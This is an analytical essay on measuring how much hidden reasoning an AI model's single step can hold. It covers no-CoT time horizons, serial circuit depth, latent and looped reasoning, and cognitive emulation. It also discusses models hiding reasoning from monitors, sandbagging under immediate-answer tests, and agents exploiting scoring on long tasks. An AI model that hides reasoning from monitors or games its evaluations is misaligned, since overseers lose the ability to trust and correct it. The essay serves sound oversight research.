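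Greenblatt then joined Ward, Gould and Woodruff in a much larger study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks with over 30,000 questions. The questions cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related topics such as hidden messages and reasoning about scheming. For the main results, they used mostly questions with very short answers, so that the model had few passes to work with.

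The researchers measured each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the time a person would need with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. They already had such times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and for the rest asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the times after showing it examples of real human times. The second was the number of tokens in the shortest successful chain of thought from eight attempts by o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing. If all eight attempts failed, they dropped the question.

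GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled every 373 days in minutes (95% interval 167 to 691) and every 437 days in tokens (341 to 571). The trend in minutes was much the same when the analysis was restricted to questions with measured human times, which makes it less likely that errors in Claude's estimates distorted the trend. A consistent error in the times could still shift every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

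Part of the three minutes may be recall, because the method credits a remembered answer with all the minutes a person would have spent working it out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual knowledge, and say that the headline figure tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. For someone worried about hidden planning, recall makes a pass look roomier than it is. (Joining several recalled facts is a separate skill, at which earlier models were poor.)

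Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction, judge whether it is being tested, or choose among the options it is given. They doubt three minutes is enough for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power.

### When one pass reaches ten minutes

Going from three minutes to ten takes log₂(10/3) ≈ 1.74 doublings, or 648 days at 373 days per doubling. The study's data end in April 2026, so one pass would reach ten minutes in early 2028. The date would be early 2027 at the fast end of the interval (167 days per doubling) and summer 2029 at the slow end (691 days).

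Ward and colleagues' own extrapolation gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or about 3,700 and 12,000 tokens. If these values are for the start of each year, the crossing comes around the middle of 2028. The date is slightly later because they extend the trend line, and GPT-5.5 was a little above it.

The starting point is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. If the true value was 0.84 minutes, one pass would reach ten minutes in late 2029 at the median rate and in early 2033 at the slow rate. If it was 62, GPT-5.5 had already passed ten minutes. The extremes are unlikely, but even for GPT-5.5, nobody could have shown from these data that a single pass stayed under ten minutes.

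The forecast was soon out of date. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on 37 of the same benchmarks. It estimates Astra's horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate for mathematics alone from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

Those figures depend on an unusual correction. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to nearly perfect scores has no clear point where it crosses 50%. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the raw fit gave an estimate of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To steady the curve, the analysis added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on the assumption that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes.

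A commenter asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data had predicted something else. The reply was that the original curve wasn't informative either, and that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people far less time. Both points seem fair. Different assumptions about the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Adding no imaginary benchmarks and leaving out the real ones on which Astra's scores barely varied gave an estimate of 9.2 minutes, but that discards much of what Astra does best.

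The 50% success horizon for one pass has probably exceeded ten minutes, more than a year before the median forecast. On the old trend, a rise from 3 to 18.7 minutes would have taken about 2.7 years. Some of the jump may come from better prompting. The Astra test used a new instruction to answer from immediate recall, which helped the model do well without writing and might have helped earlier models too. At 80% success, Astra's horizon with the imaginary benchmarks is only 1.5 minutes, because the fitted slope is about 0.55.

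One pass through Astra may also contain more successive computation than one pass through GPT-5.5. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, which would make it a looped model. OpenAI researchers objected that the coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the looping. If the reports are right, comparing the two models' horizons may mean comparing passes with different amounts of computation.

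Nguyen and Fithian's work raises a further doubt about how much a move from 3 to 30 minutes means. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and follows nearly a straight line elsewhere on that scale. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their data come from software tasks that models attempted with written reasoning, so the flat stretch may not exist for single passes. If it does, a small improvement in a model could move its measured horizon across most of that range, which makes ten minutes an awkward place to set a limit.

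### One number for very uneven abilities

The pooled horizon also does not show how much a model's ability varies from task to task. The table gives some of Astra's no-CoT results on individual benchmarks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Questions answered correctly | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| KenKen number puzzles | 15% | 15 seconds (7–25 seconds) |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 70% | 17 seconds (14–23 seconds) |
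| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes (50 seconds–2.1 minutes) |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes (1.3–1.7 minutes) |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes (17–41 minutes) |
| Decoding hidden messages | 85% | 1.7 hours (27 minutes–37 hours) |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 54% | 2.6 hours (1.7–4.8 hours) |

The longest horizon in the table is about 600 times the shortest. Astra's median across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons was two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's pooled figure. This comparison favors GPT-5.5 because the 16 exclude the benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect. On one of those, a test of following a chain of lookups, Astra made no mistakes with chains of up to ten, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% of the questions correctly.

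A reviewer should give more weight to the tasks closest to the dangerous behaviour than to the average. The small-step argument depends on a pass having little room for planning, so 17 seconds on the Tower of London is reassuring. But that puzzle involves planning a sequence of moves to rearrange coloured balls, and planning a deception may be easier or harder for a model. The results on questions about strategic scheming are less reassuring, because accuracy on these multiple-choice-style questions with numerical answers rose from 68% with GPT-5.5 to 92% with Astra.

 

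All these horizons are lower bounds. Models trained to reason in writing may perform below their ability when they must answer at once, and better prompts may improve their results. In the Astra test, including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt raised the model's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points, though the numbers gave it no information, only more tokens to compute over. Including only ten numbers cut its score on the scheming questions by 14 points. Ward and colleagues add that a model could learn to hide reasoning inside an innocent-looking answer, and so do more than their tests detect without alerting a monitor.

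Anyone setting a limit needs an upper bound to claim that a step contains at most ten minutes of human thought. A measured horizon of 20 minutes can refute that claim, at least for the kind of work tested, but one of three minutes can't establish it.

### The same measure for a whole model call

Models have far longer time horizons when they can write out their reasoning. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's data, gives a corrected figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 72 ten-minute sittings. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

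The two kinds of horizon grew at a similar pace until GPT-4. Since then, the horizon with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast, which Ward and colleagues attribute to models doing more of their reasoning in text. This was good news for a design that relies on people reading the steps, though Astra's jump suggests it may not last.

METR's figures come from testing *agents*. An agent is a model inside a program that gives it tools and calls it repeatedly until it finishes or runs out of tokens or time. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes a whole run, which may include many model calls. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

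Ward and colleagues' two measures allow a rough estimate of how much human work a single call can do. GPT-5.5's horizon was three minutes or 1,500 tokens, so at that level of difficulty a minute of human work corresponds to about 500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. Ten minutes would then take about 5,000 tokens, and a call that writes 30,000 tokens could do about an hour of human work. The rate surely varies with the model and the task, and it comes from the successes in which o3-mini used the fewest tokens. Even so, a ten-minute claim could have been true of a GPT-5.5 forward pass but far wrong for a call to the same model.

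The size of a call is better measured by the longest connected piece of work it can complete than by the sum of its passes. At three minutes each, 5,000 passes would add up to 250 hours, which is absurd, since most of them go over much the same material to produce the next word. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could work on them in parallel. Its long tasks are ones like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next move depends on what the person has already tried.

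The very long horizons are also the least certain. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring. But when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. No plausible error of this sort would reduce a 12-hour horizon to ten minutes.

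### Reasoning tokens and human response times

Time horizons compare what people and models can finish. Researchers have also studied whether both work harder on the same problems. In a study published in November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought.

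According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. This was true of individual problems and of whole types of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. The ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, took the most of both.

Such a match may partly reflect the length of the problem, because long problems take longer to read and may prompt longer answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems in which people choose the most likely explanation. Problem length alone correlated with human response time at 0.67, so the researchers removed its effect from both the human and model measures before comparing them. A clear relationship remained for some models,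 including the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

The match doesn't extend to every kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the two measures on 50 items made from invented words. The results as a whole don't support a general link between a model's tokens and human effort on such tasks, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more on the items that took people longer.

Even a perfect correlation between a model's token counts and people's working times wouldn't show how large a step is. Suppose one problem takes people a minute and another takes ten. A model that writes 100 tokens on the first and 1,000 on the second matches this pattern exactly as well as one that writes 10,000 and 100,000, a hundred times as much. A developer can use the correlation to predict which problems need a larger budget, but not how many tokens correspond to ten minutes of human work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*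 (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning budget doesn't change how well its token counts match people's working times, which also suggests that the match is a poor guide to absolute size.

The correlation doesn't settle whether a step is human in kind either. A hard problem can slow down two solvers who use entirely different methods. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about moderating online content, but states that such correlations don't establish any connection between the procedures people and models use. De Varda notes that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation happens in some form other than language. If so, two chains of thought of equal length may involve very different amounts of internal processing, since some tokens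 take much more than others.

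## Measuring a step by the depth of its hidden computation

A time horizon shows what a model managed to do in one forward pass, so it gives only a lower limit on how much thinking a pass can hold. The network's architecture sets an upper limit. Every pass goes through the same layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces a token, however hard the question is. Anyone who knows the architecture can count those operations without running the model.

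### Why a forward pass runs out of operations

In a network with 60 layers, each layer has an *attention* part, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. If the model works out at layer 30, while processing a sentence of the iron trial, that the control group received no placebo, later tokens can pick up this result through attention, but only at layer 31 or above. A chain of hidden reasoning can therefore move along the text, but each step must happen at a higher layer than the last, and the chain ends at layer 60. To continue, the model must write something down, such as "no placebo", because the next pass reads written tokens from the first layer.

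When a model writes 5,000 tokens in one call, it makes 5,000 passes, but no hidden chain of computation can be longer than one pass allows. This limits the hidden computation between one written token and the next, but not the length of the visible reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several models that exchange text.

Recurrent networks, an older design, don't have this limit. They carry an internal state from each token to the next, so their hidden chains of computation can grow with every token.

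### Counting operations in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth using *circuit depth*, a concept from complexity theory, rather than by counting layers, because people can disagree about what a layer is. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding two numbers or picking the larger. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the circuit, so operations that can run side by side don't add to it. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

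*Opaque serial depth* is the longest such path between points that people can read. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. The formal definition of a network's depth is

depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (length of the longest path in *C*)

where *f* is the function the network computes, and *C* can be any circuit that computes it and is not too large. (The circuit's size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters.) Without the size limit, a gigantic table of answers to every possible input could count as a shallow circuit. Nobody can search through all the circuits to find the shallowest, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound.

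Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, then wrote a program that does it automatically.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, and the extra depth comes mostly from having more layers. The program misses some shortcuts, so its bounds are nearly 30% higher than those derived by hand, but it takes seconds, while checking a new architecture by hand can take hours.

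The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that such networks are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is weak evidence, because this network had 28 layers and a context of only 512 tokens, while the Gemma model of similar active size had 48 layers and a far longer context.

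### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this largely to judgement. Redwood Research's version, *NLS depth*, sets a rule that a reviewer can apply before training starts. (The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node-separated".) Sheffield and colleagues accept a point in the computation as readable if it meets these conditions:

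1. The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Developers have not added new kinds of output whose meaning doesn't come from that training.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other type of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

They also require that training not pass error signals from later layers back through the outputs at such a point, as if those outputs were continuous numbers. They allow ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to read.

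The choice of rule can greatly change the measured depth. Some models pass on a weighted mixture of all the candidate tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, since they consist of familiar tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such mixtures did not appear in the model's training text. If a model reasons through 1,000 mixtures, its depth by Sheffield and colleagues' rule is about 1,000 times its depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rule.

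The two groups also count operations differently. NLS depth allows circuits of up to 10²⁶ operations and counts any function that turns two 32-bit values into one as a single operation, so several small calculations can merge into one. This reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. A depth figure therefore means little unless the developer also states how it counted operations.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of *d* numbers and a context of *S* tokens, the approximation is

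NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each layer contains four sums over roughly *d* numbers (or a few times *d*) and one over the tokens in the context. The 17 covers everything else. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 12 and 17, so each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 and the whole pass has a depth of 4,920.

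### Reasoning that stays in vectors

Meta's COCONUT, a design for latent reasoning, feeds the network's final internal state back into its first layer, so a hidden chain of computation that reaches the last layer can continue from the first. If the 60-layer network reasons this way for 1,000 passes before it writes anything, its depth is 1,000 × 4,920, or 4.92 million.

A model may reason latently even when its text is readable. Sheffield and colleagues describe a design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which can pass internal vectors along while it writes an ordinary chain of thought. These vectors form a hidden chain that runs through the entire context.

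*Looped transformers* are a milder change. They send each token through some or all of their layers several times before producing output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for a depth of eight. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes two real cases. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share their parameters, but each repetition still takes about as much computation as new layers would. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because a third brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

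Stored vectors can also lengthen a chain of hidden computation. If each of 30 calls loads the previous call's final vectors into its first layer, the chain is 30 times as deep as one pass, even if each call also writes readable text.

The table shows how these changes affect the 60-layer network.

| Version of the network | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Original | 4,920 |
| Context twice as long | 4,980 |
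| Vectors twice as wide | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice | 9,840 |
| All layers run four times | 19,680 |
| Thirty calls linked by stored vectors | 147,600 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning passes | 4,920,000 |

If the loops in a looped model share the stored vectors that attention reads, a result from a late loop can enter an early loop for the next token. Depth then grows with the number of tokens, as in a recurrent network, so this variant belongs much further down the table than its number of loops alone would place it.

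### Slow growth and two exceptions

Sheffield and colleagues found no NLS depth above 17,000 among open-weight models with a written chain of thought. They don't know the depth of closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Four latent passes through the 60-layer network would exceed 17,000.

Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models wider, added experts, or let them write more. In open models, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between parameters and data in the usual proportions, depth should grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to grow a thousandfold, an increase that 1,000 latent passes provide at once.

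Two recent open models are much deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 replaces some ordinary attention with a method that keeps an internal state and updates it with each token. An equivalent circuit can calculate these updates partly in parallel, so the model's depth increases moderately rather than in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by adding ordinary layers.

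DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep for a more trivial reason. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 operations to the path, or about 12,200 in total. But the table has only 16 numbers and the procedure has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure. Leaving the procedure out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path remains.

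A reviewer can't spot this difference from the total alone, so a developer who reports depth should also say which operations account for it.

### One model, two depths

The measured depth of a step in DiffusionGemma can depend heavily on one decision about what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a *text diffusion model*, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens.

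Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with its sister model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time. Using Google DeepMind's program, they got an upper bound of 21,235 for the sister model. If the vectors between rounds don't count as readable, DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times as high. If they do, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger ratio is typically closer to ten. (None of these figures is comparable with Redwood's 17,000.)

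Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain more than readable guesses. They restricted each vector to either its eight most likely tokens or those with a probability of at least 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the 3% cut-off, most remaining tokens were the word that finally appeared in that position, a similar word, or a word that appeared nearby. Many of the eight most likely tokens made no sense, often because the model was almost certain of the first and the other seven hardly mattered.

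This is good evidence for the lower ratio in this model. The higher ratio describes what the design permits, so Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as deep. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy training on results could make the vectors of future models much harder to read, so anyone who relies on the lower ratio needs to repeat the test after further training.

Readable intermediate states also don't show how the model gets from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose block first reads "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why.

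### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

After reports in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra used looping, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra does not reason through long chains of latent passes, because those would make its graph hundreds or thousands of times deeper. Astral Codex Ten explains this reassurance by guessing that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has the equivalent of 180. Hardly anyone would have objected to an ordinary network without looping that had 180 layers.

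The statement is hard to quantify because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and Pachocki did not say how he counted. GPT-4 is also an old model, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the usual rate of growth, an increase that large would take about three and a half to five and a half years.

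Even whether Astra uses looping is uncertain, though Fortune reported that the OpenAI researchers claim to have limited it, which implies some use. Raschka thinks looping is very likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it, and that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that there are three or four loops.

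Whether OpenAI can easily raise the number of loops matters more than the current number. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether Astra has a "dial" for loops that happens to be set low, and whether a little extra training would let it make good use of a higher setting. Huginn, a small model trained with an average of 32 loops, could use 64 in testing, but some other looped models become unreliable beyond the number of loops they trained with. An ordinary 180-layer network has no such setting, so two models with equal depth today can differ in how quickly someone could make them deeper.

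OpenAI found in its tests that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' chains of thought. Sheffield and colleagues say greater depth may have contributed, but that the cause is unclear. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would, so the model may need to write less, though looping doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself.

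A modest increase in depth could have a surprisingly large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from open-weight models that the no-CoT time horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's three minutes to nearly 19. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an estimate of 18.7 minutes. The match is probably a coincidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, the open-weight comparison had several confounders, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

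### A hundred operations in half a second

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a similar count for the brain. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second. At five milliseconds per response, the brain has time for only about 100 neural operations in a row. Feldman and Ballard argued that the brain must therefore do many things at once.

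The estimate can be used to convert depth into human time. If 100 operations take half a second, the 60-layer network's 4,920 would take about 25 seconds. But a neuron can combine thousands of inputs in one response, while an operation in the circuit combines two. It might be fairer to count each of the network's large sums as one neural operation. Each layer has about six of these sums in succession, so the network has about 360, which would take about 1.8 seconds.

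Both figures fall far short of the work that models can do in a pass. On many tasks, Astra probably does more than ten minutes' worth of human work in one pass. But in ten minutes, a brain has time for 120,000 neural operations in a row, over 300 times the network's 360. A developer could therefore claim, perhaps correctly, that a forward pass contains much less serial computation than ten minutes of human thought.

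One reason for the gap is that the formula doesn't measure knowledge. It uses the number of layers, the width and the context length, none of which changes as the model learns. The 60-layer network has a depth of 4,920 both before training, when its output is gibberish, and after it has learned the contents of a medical library. Recalling the result of a long investigation needn't take more operations than recalling the capital of France.

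Depth also doesn't measure parallel computation. A standard network of this size has about 12 billion parameters and performs about 12 billion multiplications per token, an average of 2.5 million for each operation on its longest path. Doubling its width would quadruple the multiplications but add only 5% to the depth. A wide network could in principle do hidden planning by comparing a million short plans and choosing the best in 20 rounds, so a limit on depth restricts long chains of reasoning more than broad searches.

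Parallel work can even replace some chains of steps that look unavoidably serial. Suppose each entry in a list points to another, and the task is to follow these pointers for 1,024 moves. A person would look up one entry after another. A network could first work out where two moves lead from every entry at once, then combine those results to get four moves, then eight, and reach 1,024 in ten rounds. Trained models may not discover this method, but a network does not necessarily need as many sequential steps as a person.

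Depth also doesn't show whether a network reasons the way a human does. Two networks of the same depth can reject the iron trial for different reasons, one because the trial had no control group and the other because of its wording.

It is also unclear how low a limit would have to be to exclude serious planning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a threshold from the researcher Fabien Roger, who would still describe a model as relying mainly on text if its hidden chains stayed below 100,000 serial operations. He counts about 400 for one pass through GPT-3, so the threshold allows 250 loops. But the NLS formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, so 12 loops would nearly reach the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted there, thinks thresholds of this size are useless. Experts on circuit complexity told him that a depth limit has to be very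 low before it rules out much.

### Folding written steps into one pass

Training can also put more reasoning into a forward pass without changing its depth. Suppose a model writes five short segments before giving a verdict on the iron trial, one each on the participants, the control group, the randomisation, the sample size and the risk of bias. A developer can remove the first segment from the training examples, train the model until its verdicts are as accurate as before, and then do the same for each remaining segment. If this works, the model eventually gives its verdict without writing any segments first. Sheffield and colleagues say that such training leaves NLS depth unchanged, because the network has the same layers and still treats its tokens as language.

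The extra work fits because the original passes didn't use all their capacity. If a segment needed only ten layers of hidden work, the other 50 were available for the extra work. The five checks also barely depend on each other, so the network can run them in parallel. Depth limits how much work a developer can fold into a pass when each part relies on the one before. If each check took 15 layers and needed the previous check's result, only four would fit into a pass, unless training found a shorter method.

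A developer may cause some folding unintentionally. Penalties for long answers reward a model for getting the same result with less writing, and the definition of NLS depth deliberately excludes these penalties. Christiano's distillation can cause folding on a much larger scale. In the earlier example, the fourth model has to match 1,111 human sittings in one call. If all four models share the 60-layer design and answer without written reasoning, they all have the same depth of 4,920. A reviewer would have to repeat the no-CoT tests after each round of training to detect the folding.

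## Testing whether a step is human in kind

A step might reject the iron trial because it has no control group or because of its wording, and neither working time nor depth shows which. Cognitive emulation addresses this problem most directly, because it requires every part of an AI system to reason as a person would.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that are, for example, "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program that searches millions of positions would fail this standard even if it played exactly as well as an average club player.

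Conjecture wants to emulate the logic of human thought rather than copy neurons. A step can run on a neural network, ordinary code or anything else, as long as it meets two conditions. Its outputs and effects must be those that a human mind would logically produce, and it must not "leak", meaning that no unaccounted-for computation may happen behind it. Conjecture compares the second condition to the programming language Rust, which blocks unsafe uses of memory except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe". Developers would similarly mark every part of an emulation that nobody understands. Conjecture calls the computation in those parts "Magic" and expects to need some of it.

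Suppose a step checks whether the iron trial was randomised. Ordinary code finds the methods paragraph, a small neural network classifies whether it describes random assignment, and more code records the result. The developer would mark the network as Magic. If the network's output also depends on the journal's name, the step leaks, even if its results are usually right.

Conjecture also proposes a *swap test*. If a scheme involves people, a developer should be able to replace them with emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves. In Ought's relay experiment, 41 programmers in a row failed to fix one wrong line of code. To pass the test, emulations of those programmers should leave similar notes and get stuck in similar places. A model that spotted the bug in a second would fail, even though it would be more useful.

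Small differences between a person and a component can add up in a large scheme. If a component's verdict differs from a person's 1% of the time, a tree of 259 steps has a 93% chance of containing at least one different verdict. But two statisticians also disagree sometimes, so the developer should first swap one statistician for another and see how much the results change. The swap test covers only the situations in which somebody runs it, so a component could behave like a person in every test and differently in a rare case that nobody tested.

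### From safety proposal to software roadmap

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) claims that the systems it proposes follow the same reasoning processes as people, but offers no test of this claim. It describes libraries of "AI macros" that do human-level tasks, use models trained for specific jobs, and show their workings in language that people can read and edit. It rules out autonomous agents, ever-larger models and training a whole system end to end. This is a little more concrete than Conjecture's first post, in which the company withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI.

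Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of the company's founders, later presented the idea as part of a plan for better software in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), which also appeared as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. They describe cognitive software as doing the jobs that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper, which is close to the idea of a human-sized step. The roadmap's early phases include a programming language for instructions like these and ways to combine many small programs without losing track of what they do. Cognitive emulation is the last of its five phases.

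The fourth phase would give developers more control over what a model knows. They would teach it a fact, check how it had generalised, and undo the change if it had learned something unwanted. Ideally, they would start with an "empty language model" trained on patterns but no facts, then add only the facts its job requires. This could bring a step's knowledge much closer to the reference human's, but Leahy and Alfour say that building such a model is too expensive for them. They also postpone explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it. Until they do, nobody can check whether a component reasons in the way Conjecture intends.

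### What critics object to

The earliest complaint was that the proposal contained no method. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* called it a wish and not a research agenda, because little of the alignment problem would remain if developers could just follow an instruction to build humanlike systems without Magic. Another, commenting on a copy of it, called it a list of desired properties with no "how". Three readers asked in *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* what the building blocks would be and which past work showed that they could be both powerful and understandable. Someone promised a follow-up post in reply, and a commenter later asked whether it was still planned. The roadmap describes the software in more detail, but it doesn't explain what makes a component's reasoning human.

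A player rated about 1400 also objected to the chess example. The player looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on intuition about which moves are good, developed by solving puzzles and playing many games. Nobody can pass on this intuition in words. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, seemed to the player to play in much the same way. If so, a system could be good at chess for human reasons and still be unreadable.

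Conjecture partly concedes the point, because it counts much of human intuition as Magic. But then its two aims conflict. An experienced statistician judges a trial partly by intuition, so a faithful emulation of her would contain a lot of Magic. Replacing that intuition with explicit rules would make the step easier to read but less like her thinking, and would lose some of her tacit knowledge.

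Several commenters doubted that a human-like mind would stay safe once people could copy it thousands of times or run it a thousand times faster. Another pointed out that running one copy at human speed offers little that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone. One reply was that developers could inspect an emulation's connections, restore its memory to an earlier state and rerun it through thousands of test situations. That would be an advantage over an employee, but it comes from the emulation being software, so a system that thought in an alien way would have it too.

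The human level may also be easy to exceed. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes Leahy as saying that he expects it to be "straightforwardly possible" to make an emulation superhuman just by changing variables, and that this would be fatal. His safety claim covers only a responsible user who follows an exact protocol. The response objects that such a system would look much like any other black box from the outside. Human-likeness would then depend on the system's settings, and outsiders would have to trust whoever controlled them.

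Another commenter pointed out that human ability has no fixed upper limit. People were bad at arithmetic before they had positional numerals, in which the 3 in 36 means thirty, and became surprisingly good at it afterwards. Even the way a person does simple sums depends on the person and the technique.

### The same answers and errors

Calling a model's reasoning step human-like could mean that the model gives the same answers and makes the same errors as a person, gives the same reasons, or uses the same internal method. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, even for a sum as simple as 36 + 59.

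Asked for 36 + 59, a person and a model will both usually answer 95, and a developer can learn almost nothing from that about how they got there. Wrong answers are more informative. Someone who adds column by column and forgets to carry gets 85, while someone who adds 60 and forgets to subtract one gets 96. To test whether a model makes the same errors as people, a developer can give both the same few thousand sums under matched conditions, then compare which ones they get wrong and what wrong answers they give.

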